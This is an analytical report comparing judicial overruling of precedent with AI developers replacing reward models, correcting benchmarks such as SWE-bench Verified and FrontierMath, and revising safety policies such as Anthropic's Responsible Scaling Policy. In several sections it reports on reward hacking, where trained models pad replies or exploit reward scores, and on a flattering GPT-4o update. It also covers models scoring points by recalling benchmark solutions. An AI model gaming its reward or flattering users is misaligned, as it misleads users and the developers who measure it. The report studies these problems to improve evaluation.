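OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and style. More notice helps people move their work but does little about losing a warmth and style they prefer. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27%). In 93 posts, people expressed both attachment and practical dependence. One user called the sudden loss "a huge blow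 to business". People also objected to losing the choice of model. In a larger collection of about 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) identified a separate theme about how OpenAI had handled the change, including notice periods and whether the replacement was ready. Neither collection shows how common these feelings were among users who didn't join the protest.

OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had more of the qualities people had missed. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Fifteen days is short for someone rebuilding a working routine, though users had known since August that the model might go. The 0.1% figure doesn't measure how much each user lost, and if it counts everyone,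 it understates the share among those who could choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users.

The delay probably reduced the harm, because most people had moved to newer models by the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o. But OpenAI had named GPT-5.1 as one of the models its users' feedback had improved, and it retired that model from ChatGPT on March 11, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who had switched to GPT-5.1 had to switch again within months.

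Waiting also has a downside. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) considers why companies may keep a system longer than is technically optimal when people are attached to it. This is especially awkward if users are attached to a fault. Some of the people who valued GPT-4o's warmth may have valued the kind of agreement a better reward model would discourage, and giving them more notice would not make them like the correction.

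### When a better model gets old cases wrong

A new model can disappoint people even if it is more accurate overall. Suppose an old model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly and its replacement answers 85. The new model may have kept all 80 correct answers and added 5. Or it may have correctly answered all 20 questions the old model missed, but missed 15 that the old model got right. Researchers call those 15 cases negative flips. A user who relied on the old answers will notice them more than the improved average.

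*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early study of the problem, added a training penalty that encourages the new model to keep the old model's correct answers. Developers choose how heavily to weight the penalty against ordinary accuracy.

*MUSCLE* (2024), from Apple, applies a similar idea to language models by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to make the new model more compatible with the old one. On classification tasks, where the model chooses among fixed answers, the adapter reduced negative flips by 40% when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 and by 39% in an update of another model, Vicuna. It also raised accuracy by up to 7% in these updates. On math problems, it reduced negative flips by 29% when Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5. These reductions are relative, so a 40% reduction would lower a flip rate of 10% to 6%.

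The method worked much less well when the old model was far behind and had little worth keeping. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it reduced flips in classification by only 1% to 5%. On the math problems, of which Phi 1 had solved just 3.4%, the adapter reduced flips by 2% and made the new model less accurate.

Developers can also count flips when they replace a reward model. A flip is a pair of responses that the old model ranked as people did and the new model ranks the other way. Developers need reliable human judgments for this, because if a recorded judgment is wrong, an apparent flip may be a correction.

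### Choosing how to make the change

The best method depends on what is wrong with the reward model and on who depends on it.

| Method | What it helps with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement, restarting the trained model | Outdated standards and habits already learned | Repeats the training and breaks comparisons with old scores |
| Adding new judgments to the old ones | Outputs the old judgments didn't cover | Keeps outdated judgments, and each round takes longer to train |
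| Combining several reward models | Errors that the models don't share | Shared errors remain, and running several models costs more |
| Adding penalties for specific faults | Bad habits that someone has noticed | Misses the rest |
| Staged rollout | Limits how many people an error reaches and gives users time to adapt | Leaves the reward model's error in place |

Adding data is the natural first choice when the standard is still right but the reward model was trained on too few examples. It works badly when the standard has changed. If the shop has 30,000 old comparisons that favor polite replies and adds 10,000 that favor accurate ones, three-quarters of its data will still reflect the old standard. It would do better to discard or relabel the old comparisons in which politeness and accuracy conflict.

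An ensemble of reward models can average its members' scores or use the lowest one, which requires an output to score well on all of them. When Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds, ensembles of small reward models did no better than the latest model alone. With larger reward models, both kinds of ensemble came close to the results of pooling all the data. An ensemble does not protect against a mistake that every member learned from the same judges.

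A developer can correct a reward model during a training run by adding penalties. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model periodically read samples of the training outputs and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. In counseling and creative writing, the penalties let training run longer before quality fell. They still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the faults they had found.

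Some developers reduce the need for replacement by limiting how much training relies on the reward model. *Rufus-Air* put the stage that uses the reward model last, so that the model being trained would spend less time learning from scores it could exploit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) kept training close to a reference model, and found that resetting that reference model periodically helped more than letting training move further from it.

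Staged rollout can accompany any of these methods. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes one version, in which organizations can turn older models back on for a limited period while they adapt their work. A developer can similarly run the old and new reward models together for a while, scoring the same outputs with both. It can then have people judge the cases where the scores differ before the switch, and estimate how last year's results compare with this year's.

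## Correcting labels and benchmarks

When two reward models disagree, a developer can ask people which one is right. The people's answers become labels, and some will be wrong. A few wrong labels among thousands usually do little harm in training data, but they can matter more in a test, where a model loses a point each time it correctly answers a mislabeled item.

### How wrong labels can reverse a ranking

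Some labels were mistaken from the start, some have gone out of date, and others are wrong because a question has two defensible answers and whoever wrote the answer key thought of only one. Coding tests usually use small programs instead of human graders, and a program may require a detail that wasn't in the question.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and 50 of them have the wrong label. Model A gets 96% of the correctly labeled items right, and its answers match none of the 50 wrong labels. Model B gets only 92% of the correctly labeled items right, but it has learned 40 of the wrong labels.

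| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the 950 sound items | 912 | 874 |
| Points on the 50 mislabeled items | 0 | 40 |
| Published score | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Score without the mislabeled items | 96% | 92% |
| Highest possible score with the labels corrected | 96.2% | 88.4% |

B wins on the flawed test although A is clearly better. A model can learn wrong labels if the same people labeled the test and the model's training data and made the same mistakes in both, or if the test ended up in the training data.

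More generally, if *e* is the share of items with wrong labels, *s* is a model's accuracy on the sound items and *m* is the share of wrong labels it matches, then

score = (1 − *e*)*s* + *em*.

With the figures above, B overtakes A once about 4.8% of the labels are wrong. At 3.3%, A would still lead by more than a percentage point. If neither model matched any wrong labels, the errors would lower both scores in the same proportion, and A would lead at any error rate.

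*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across 10 popular test sets. An algorithm flagged items where a trained model confidently predicted a different label, and people then checked the flagged items. Removing or correcting the errors they found did not change the models' rankings. This is compatible with the example, in which B has learned most of the mistakes and the error rate is a little higher. By 2026, auditors of harder tests were finding error rates several times as high.

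The errors auditors find also depend on which items they check. If they check only the items that a good model failed, they will miss any wrong labels that the model matched. In the example, A failed 88 items, including all 50 with wrong labels, while B failed 86, including only 10 of those 50. A developer who reviewed only B's failures would miss the other 40 wrong labels, which raise B's score.

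### Graders who change their standard

An item on a math test has a right answer that a careful person can find, but someone grading an assistant's replies often has to decide what counts as good. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar et al. (2024) present a tool that helps people write criteria for grading a language model's outputs and turn them into automatic checks. They found that people need criteria to grade outputs but also work out their criteria by grading. They call this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen, so people could not have written them all in advance.

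Suppose someone is grading 200 replies from the online shop's assistant. At first she checks whether each reply is polite and gets the refund rules right. The 120th reply promises that the courier will call tomorrow, which the shop can't guarantee, so she starts failing replies that make such promises. She had already passed several with the same fault. Although she was careful throughout, her first 119 labels follow a different standard from the rest.

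She can fix this by regrading the early replies. She could have avoided it by keeping her original criteria, but then she would have kept passing replies that mislead customers. The drift matters most when she is comparing two models. If she grades all the old model's replies first, the new model is graded by the stricter standard and may score lower without being any worse. Grading the replies in random order, without knowing which model wrote them, spreads the change in her standard across both models.

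A team that revises its grading criteria should regrade a sample of the outputs it cares about, because checking the new version against a benchmark is not enough. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) found that revised grading instructions could preserve an AI judge's agreement with a benchmark while shifting its preferences on other kinds of material.

### Two coding tests that OpenAI abandoned

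SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies hidden tests, many of them written for the original repair. Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. Developers were soon routinely reporting scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, when they released new models.

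Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. For example, one problem's tests failed any fix that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

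The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 had trouble with them. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 on the test, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

Some of the models' points came from problems they should not have been able to solve. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible, which would be worth 6.2 percentage points. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and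 each of the three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Like model B, they had learned parts of a flawed answer key.

This contamination also made the benchmark hard to repair. Better tests could have fixed the 82 problems, but the models would still have seen many of the solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores and asked other developers to do the same. Its announcement did not include a corrected set or rescored old results. The developers who had advertised their scores had an interest in the benchmark's accuracy, and so did OpenAI, because its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, involves tracking progress in coding.

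OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a test developed by Scale AI, as a replacement. It had found less contamination in this test but had not yet done a similar audit of its tasks. A post published the next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, objected to the switch. A commenter on the post later said they had audited the whole set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter had reported this to the project and received no reply.

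OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the decision. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, engineers reviewed the flagged tasks, with five assigned to each, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the total. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

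The best models were passing 587 of the tasks, or 80.3%. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers' higher count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 105. A model can pass a broken task if the test is so weak that it accepts an incomplete repair, which the engineers found was the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test for this reason. The errors therefore raised some scores and lowered others, and nobody can tell the net effect without rescoring.

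Other organizations had put work into using the test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published SWE-Bench Pro results on its dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that staff had fixed faults in the software that ran the test and checked their setup by reproducing OpenAI's result for GPT-5.4. Developers who followed OpenAI's advice in February had to look for another test four and a half months later. OpenAI didn't name a replacement this time. It called for experienced software developers to write new tests from scratch and announced no rescoring of old results.

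### Epoch's repair of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, chose to repair its FrontierMath test, a set of original math problems that typically take a specialist several hours. The hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. Early human reviews had suggested that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied.

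On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and promised new scores once people had checked them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch had fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Some of the errors had stood for 19 months, since the test's launch in November 2024. Developers had cited scores during that time, including OpenAI, which reported about 25% for o3 in December 2024, according to Digital Applied.

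Epoch tested a selection of notable models on the new version. Their scores rose, but their rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Epoch's announcement as reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Going by the formula above, this is probably because most of the problems were unpublished, so models had little chance to learn the wrong answers, and the errors would have lowered every model's score in roughly the same proportion. OpenAI's models are a possible exception, because OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

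The corrections may not explain all of GPT-5.5's higher score on the new Tier 4. Digital Applied reports that the model scored about 35.4% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the increase to the corrected problems. Epoch had corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. If GPT-5.5 earned all its old points on the 31 sound problems, it solved about 57% of those. If it did equally well on the corrected problems, it should have scored about 57% on the new version too. Chance or different test settings may account for some of the remaining 15 points. Digital Applied acknowledges that the two scores came from different reports and gives the second a margin of about 7 points either way.

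### METR's mistake in fitting a curve

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, corrected a mistake in its statistics in March 2026. It reports each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs. METR gives a model about 230 tasks, lasting from a second to more than 20 hours, and fits the curve

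chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the procedure for finding *h* and *β* penalized steepness, which made every curve slightly too flat. This matters most for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to show where they start to fail. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. If *β* is 1, its time horizon is 8 hours. If the penalty lowers *β* to 0.9 and the curve still passes through the same point, the estimate rises to 9.3 hours. For weak models, the penalty tended to make the time horizon too short.

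METR fixed the mistake on March 3, lowering its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It had been publishing time horizons since March 2025, so the mistake may have stood for about a year. Other people had used the figures in the meantime. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its numbers directly from METR, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose writer now works at METR, made time-horizon forecasts for 2026. If someone had predicted in January that a model would reach a 24-hour time horizon by December, the correction would have made that prediction harder to fulfil, though no model had changed.

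METR recalculated its old estimates along with the new ones. It did not have to rerun any models, because their successes and failures were the same and only the curve had changed.

METR also tested other ways of fitting the data, some of which had larger effects than the mistake. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest time horizon, reasonable alternatives to the curve lowered the estimate by up to about a third. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered it by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR published these results but kept its method, even though a curve with the same steepness for every model predicted results on unseen tasks slightly better. Nelson thinks courts should treat precedents similarly, correcting demonstrable errors and keeping reasonable earlier choices, though METR does not make that comparison. If METR had switched methods every time an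 alternative looked slightly better, readers would have struggled to tell changes in the models from changes in the method.

### Keeping old and new results comparable

The cost of rescoring depends on which part of the evaluation changed.

| What changed | What the evaluator must do for old results |
|---|---|
| The formula that turns results into a score | Recalculate from stored results |
| The answer key or the automatic tests | Mark stored answers again |
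| The question or the tools a model may use | Run the old models again |

An evaluator who has stored every answer can correct a wrong answer key and rescore every model, even those that no longer exist. Changing the questions is harder because the models have to be run again. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it added 73, removed 15 and altered 53, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, some needed a lot of work to run, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend much.

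Version numbers help readers avoid comparing results from different tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels the old estimates version 1.0 and the new ones version 1.1, and includes a dated list of changes. Epoch likewise keeps the first version of FrontierMath available. When METR introduced version 1.1, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. Someone who compared GPT-5's old figure with a newer model's version 1.1 figure could mistake a change in the test for progress in AI. But readers can't use version numbers to convert one score into the other, and a correction can change scores within a version, as METR's did in March.

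Running the old and new versions side by side shows where a difference comes from. METR had changed its tasks and the software that ran them at the same time. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new tasks, using both the old and new software in each case. On the old tasks, the new software lowered the estimate for o3 from 94 minutes to 78 but raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, the two systems gave nearly the same results. METR concluded that the change of tasks and random variation mattered more than the software. OpenAI had no such comparison for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

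The revised tasks also changed METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving. Estimated time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for most newer models rose. On the old test, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023, compared with every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the improved test worth the change. These figures predate the correction in March.

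For the trend since 2019, METR combined new estimates with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not retested. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. Reusing the old estimates makes this agreement less reassuring, because those three models' time horizons might also have fallen on the new tasks, as GPT-4's did. If so, time horizons have grown faster than the combined trend indicates.

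Evaluators can also link two tests statistically, using models scored on both. The simplest method converts each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. It assumes that moving to a harder test lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount. Suppose one model scores 60% on the old test and 40% on the new one, and another scores 70% and 51%. Both models' log-odds fall by about 0.81. A third model that scored 80% on the old test but is no longer available would probably have scored about 64% on the new one.

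The method fails if switching to the new test shifts some models' scores more than others'. If an evaluator removes the 50 mislabeled items from the 1,000-item test, model A's log-odds rise by 0.84 but model B's by 0.08. A conversion based on A would be badly wrong for B, and an average would be wrong for both. An evaluator who finds a gap like that should publish the old and new scores separately and check whether one of the models has learned the errors in the old test.

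## Where the comparison between courts and AI developers holds

An evaluator who corrects a benchmark must decide what to do about the old scores, much as a court that overrules a precedent must decide what to do about cases already decided under it. Earlier research comparing law with AI has focused more on how past decisions can guide new ones than on when to discard them.

### Models as judges

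*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) compares lawmaking with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. A developer can tell a model to be fair, but how the model applies the word depends on its training. Lawmakers have a similar difficulty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it keeps out bicycles, strollers or an ambulance on call. Each decision about a doubtful case makes the next one easier to predict. Caputo suggests that developers clarify their principles in the same way. After people choose a principle such as fairness, a language model would write examples of how to apply it, and the people would pick the ones that match what they meant. People who disagree about principles might still agree about many of the examples.

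Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, goes further and treats models themselves as judges. Training data correspond to precedent, and a model's answer corresponds to a holding. When precedent supports several outcomes, a judge uses principles to choose among them, and developers use further training to make models do the same. Caputo proposes ranking the principles, to settle which one prevails when two conflict, and illustrating each with decided cases.

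Precedents are only loosely comparable to training data, because a precedent can bind a judge who has read it and disagrees with it. A training example only makes some of a model's answers a little more likely, and a developer can outweigh it with contrary examples. Kornhauser's puzzle about following a decision one thinks wrong therefore arises for the developer rather than for the model, since the developer may know that last year's standard was mistaken and still have reasons to keep it. The comparison between a court that overrules and a developer that replaces a reward model, label or benchmark, and the use of one formula for both, are this report's own.

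### Deciding by past cases

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether people and language models make better decisions when they follow past cases instead of written rules. Their method has three steps:

1. Software finds the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply, which is a simple form of distinguishing.
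3. The outcomes of the chosen precedents determine the new decision.

In one task, the deciders chose whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and the right answer was whatever the moderators had done. In the other task, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the right answer was the average rating given by people with similar experience of online abuse. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate decisions were with precedents than with written rules.

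| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Had often seen toxic posts but not been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had often seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole, a community about personal disputes | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Most of this benefit appeared only when the precedents were binding. After reviewing the past cases, participants also gave a decision that did not have to follow them. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. The exception was the AmItheAsshole community, where free decisions were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones.

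The study was small, with 95 participants, and the human result for the Coronavirus community comes from a single batch of 10 comments. It also measured accuracy as agreement with what the group had decided, so it is better evidence of predictability than of whether the decisions were right. If moderators had been wrong to remove a certain kind of comment, a method that repeated their mistake would have scored better. Chen and Zhang assume stare decisis and treat past judgments as reliable. They also checked that the communities' rules had not changed significantly during the period. Their results support following precedent while a standard is sound, but they don't help a developer who doubts the standard.

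### Two worked cases

The formula for overruling, *p* > 1/2 + *rK*/(2*g*), also applies to AI standards. Here *p* is the chance that the new standard is better, *g* is the yearly gain if it is better or loss if it is worse, *K* is the switching cost, and *r* is the discount rate. Developers need a higher *r* than courts because their standards soon become obsolete. If a developer expects to scrap any reward model within about a year, a gain of $1 a year is worth about $1 today, so *r* is about 1. For a benchmark with about five useful years left, *r* is about 0.25.

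Suppose the online shop's reward model favors long replies. After asking people to compare some recent replies, the developers are 90% sure that a new reward model would be better. Switching would cost $80,000 for more comparisons and retraining the assistant. When the assistant has had little training against the old reward model, its replies are only slightly too long, and the error costs the shop $60,000 a year. After heavy training, nearly every reply is padded, and the error costs $400,000 a year.

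The other case is a widely cited test with some wrong answers in its key. The evaluator could replace it with a new test, which would be worth $300,000 a year if it is better. But switching would cost $1.2 million, mostly because other people would have to rerun old models and redo their comparisons. The evaluator could instead correct the key and regrade the stored answers for $80,000. This would be worth only $200,000 a year because the test would keep its other weaknesses, but the evaluator can be surer that the correction is an improvement.

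| Change | *p* | *g* per year | *r* | *K* | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reward model, after light training | 90% | $60,000 | 1 | $80,000 | 117% | Keep the old one |
| New reward model, after heavy training | 90% | $400,000 | 1 | $80,000 | 60% | Replace it |
| New benchmark | 80% | $300,000 | 0.25 | $1,200,000 | 100% | Keep the old one |
| Corrected benchmark | 95% | $200,000 | 0.25 | $80,000 | 55% | Correct it |

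The reward model has the same fault before and after heavy training, but only the harm after that training justifies replacing the model. The benchmark is clearly worth correcting but not worth replacing, even if the evaluator is certain that the new test is better.

Whether the evaluator replaces the benchmark depends on whose costs it counts. If it counted only the $100,000 of the $1.2 million that it would pay itself, the threshold for a new test would fall from 100% to about 54%, and it would switch. Judges don't bear the reliance costs of their decisions either, but they usually hear from someone who would bear them.

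### Correcting the past and testing the future

METR corrected a year of time horizons by recalculating them from stored results. Courts can rarely correct past decisions so easily. When a court overrules a precedent, the new rule generally applies to cases that are still open, but most people who lost under the old rule years ago get nothing. Reopening their cases would mean finding old evidence and taking money back from people who have since spent it.

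Rescoring doesn't undo decisions people made based on the old scores. A company that chose a model because of its rank on a flawed test may have spent months building a product around it. Even if the new scores show that the company chose badly, switching would still take work. *K* can therefore be substantial for a developer, although it is lower than for a court.

A developer can also test a replacement before adopting it. Suppose the shop's developers are only 55% sure that the new reward model is better, and the other figures are the same as after heavy training. Switching at once would lose them $40,000 on average. If they first ran a $10,000 trial that showed for certain which reward model is better, and switched only if the new one won, they would gain $166,000 on average. A court can study how a rule has worked in another state, but it can't apply both rules to the same cases.

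A trial can have the same fault the developer is trying to correct, as OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update did. A short trial also can't show what users will miss about a model once they've had a year to get used to it.

### When long use is a warning

Lawyers often trust a precedent more after long use, because any serious fault should have been noticed by then. But heavy use can be a reason to trust a reward model less, because training a model against it produces outputs unlike those the reward model learned to judge.

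People also look for loopholes in legal rules, such as ways around the limits on campaign contributions. But they often face an opponent with a reason to object, and the dispute may reach a judge. During training, nobody objects to a padded reply unless the developer has arranged for people to check replies. Training can also turn up a weakness in days, while lawyers might take years to notice one.

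Time alone does not damage a reward model in this way. If a developer uses one only to sort a fixed set of replies, it could be as reliable after three years as on the first day, unless people's standards have changed. Developers should therefore check a reward model after a certain amount of training against it, whatever its age.

### Reasons and opponents

Courts usually publish reasons for important decisions, so a later judge can check whether those reasons still hold, but a label usually records only the result. Suppose a moderator in 2020 removed a comment that linked to a medical study. If she thought the study was false and later research confirmed the study, her decision is out of date. If she removed the comment because it was an advertisement, her decision may still be sound. Someone reviewing the label in 2026 can't tell which reason she had. To save people work, Chen and Zhang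 asked them only whether a past case applied, not why. Writing a one-sentence reason for each difficult label would take little effort and make the label much easier to revise.

Courts also hear from both sides, and dissenting judges can publish their objections. In *Slaughter*, readers could compare the majority's claims about workability with Justice Sotomayor's reply. A developer can revise a standard without hearing from anyone the change will leave worse off. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but users learned of them only after the company had withdrawn it.

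An AI developer that revises its own safety standard for releasing models has a financial interest in the decision, because a looser standard would let it sell them sooner. A judge who owned shares in a company would have to leave that company's case to a colleague, but the developer decides for itself whether its standard is too strict.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

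Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards, but it now only recommends stronger protection against states stealing its models, which it had previously committed to for more capable models. It still makes a narrower promise to delay as needed if it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has that lead. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

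The company's main reason is that risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped when it wrote the original policy. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

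thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund note that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. Kozel would say that a careful reader of that footnote had notice that this could happen. But Williams and Freund also write that Anthropic gave, and failed to correct, the impression that its pledge was binding.

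The time-inconsistency argument, which Anderlini and colleagues made about courts, helps explain the critics' distrust. A pledge to pause is easy to keep until a model may be dangerous and competitors are close behind, which is when the pledge is supposed to matter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them. Competition was also not new, since Anthropic had competitors when it made the pledge.

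But by this argument, breaking a promise is wrong only if the promise was worth keeping. In the model, a tough ruling is better when judged in advance. If a pause by one company would make the world less safe, the pledge was a mistake from the start or became one when governments failed to act, and dropping it corrected the error. Anthropic also changed the policy before competitors had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word. The weakness in Anthropic's case is its assumption that it is safer than the companies that would overtake it. Every developer can believe this about itself, and none will pause if they all act on that belief.

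The old pledge was also less binding than a precedent in the model, where chance determines whether precedent covers the next case. Anthropic itself decided whether an AI model had crossed a threshold. As Williams and Freund note, the company had a reason not to find that one had, because that finding would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic says it added the safeguards anyway when it was unsure. The new promise to delay has a similar problem, because the company judges whether it is in the lead, and the promise applies mainly when the company would lose least by delaying.

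Anthropic did make the change openly. It could have kept the old wording and defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it wrote that this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. The Supreme Court has sometimes changed its rules in this less open way, depriving a precedent of its force while denying that it had overruled it. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to prefer it to commitments that the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

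### Rules for changing a standard

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its Responsible Scaling Policy propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. The same procedure applies whether a change loosens the policy or tightens it. The company has used it often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on July 8.

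Publishing reasons is the easiest safeguard to add, and Anthropic already gave fairly detailed reasons for version 3.0. Published reasons would be more useful if a company also said what kind of error it was correcting. Readers can check whether a test was faulty or circumstances have changed, but a change in the company's priorities needs a different argument. A company could also publish the best internal objection to a change, as courts publish dissents. Anthropic shares internal reviewers' comments on its risk reports with the board and the trust, but it has not promised to publish them.

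Notice periods give people time to adjust and to object. Anthropic's rules let it change its safety policy without notice, and it announced version 3.0 on the day that version took effect. Sixty days' notice of a looser safety standard would let employees, customers and regulators respond before the company acted on it. A company should still be able to tighten its standard at once when it discovers a danger, and to withdraw a faulty model quickly, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

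Outside approval deals more directly with the conflict of interest. Anthropic's board has the final say on changes to the policy and only consults the trust. For some risk reports on its most capable models, the company must ask an outside reviewer with no financial interest in it to publish an assessment, but the reviewer can't block a release. An approver with a veto would be a stronger check, but it might be slow or poorly informed, and it could keep a bad standard in force. A company that chose its own approver could pick a lenient one, so a regulator or an industry body would be a better choice.

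The formula sets a higher bar for loosening safeguards than for adding them when lacking a necessary safeguard does more harm than keeping an unnecessary one. Suppose that keeping an unnecessary safeguard causes society a loss of 10 a year, while lacking a necessary one causes a loss of 90. If switching itself causes no loss, a company should drop the safeguard only if it is more than 90% sure it is unnecessary, but should add it if there is more than a 10% chance it is necessary.

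Overconfidence makes the standard even harder to meet. A company that is right only 75% of the time when it feels certain can't reach a 90% chance of being right on its own judgment. It would need evidence from someone with less to gain before it dropped the safeguard.

Anthropic accepts a version of this idea. It says it will try not to make its published safety goals less ambitious simply because it can't meet them. It also requires the board and the trust, not just two executives, to approve any decision to go ahead that depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway.

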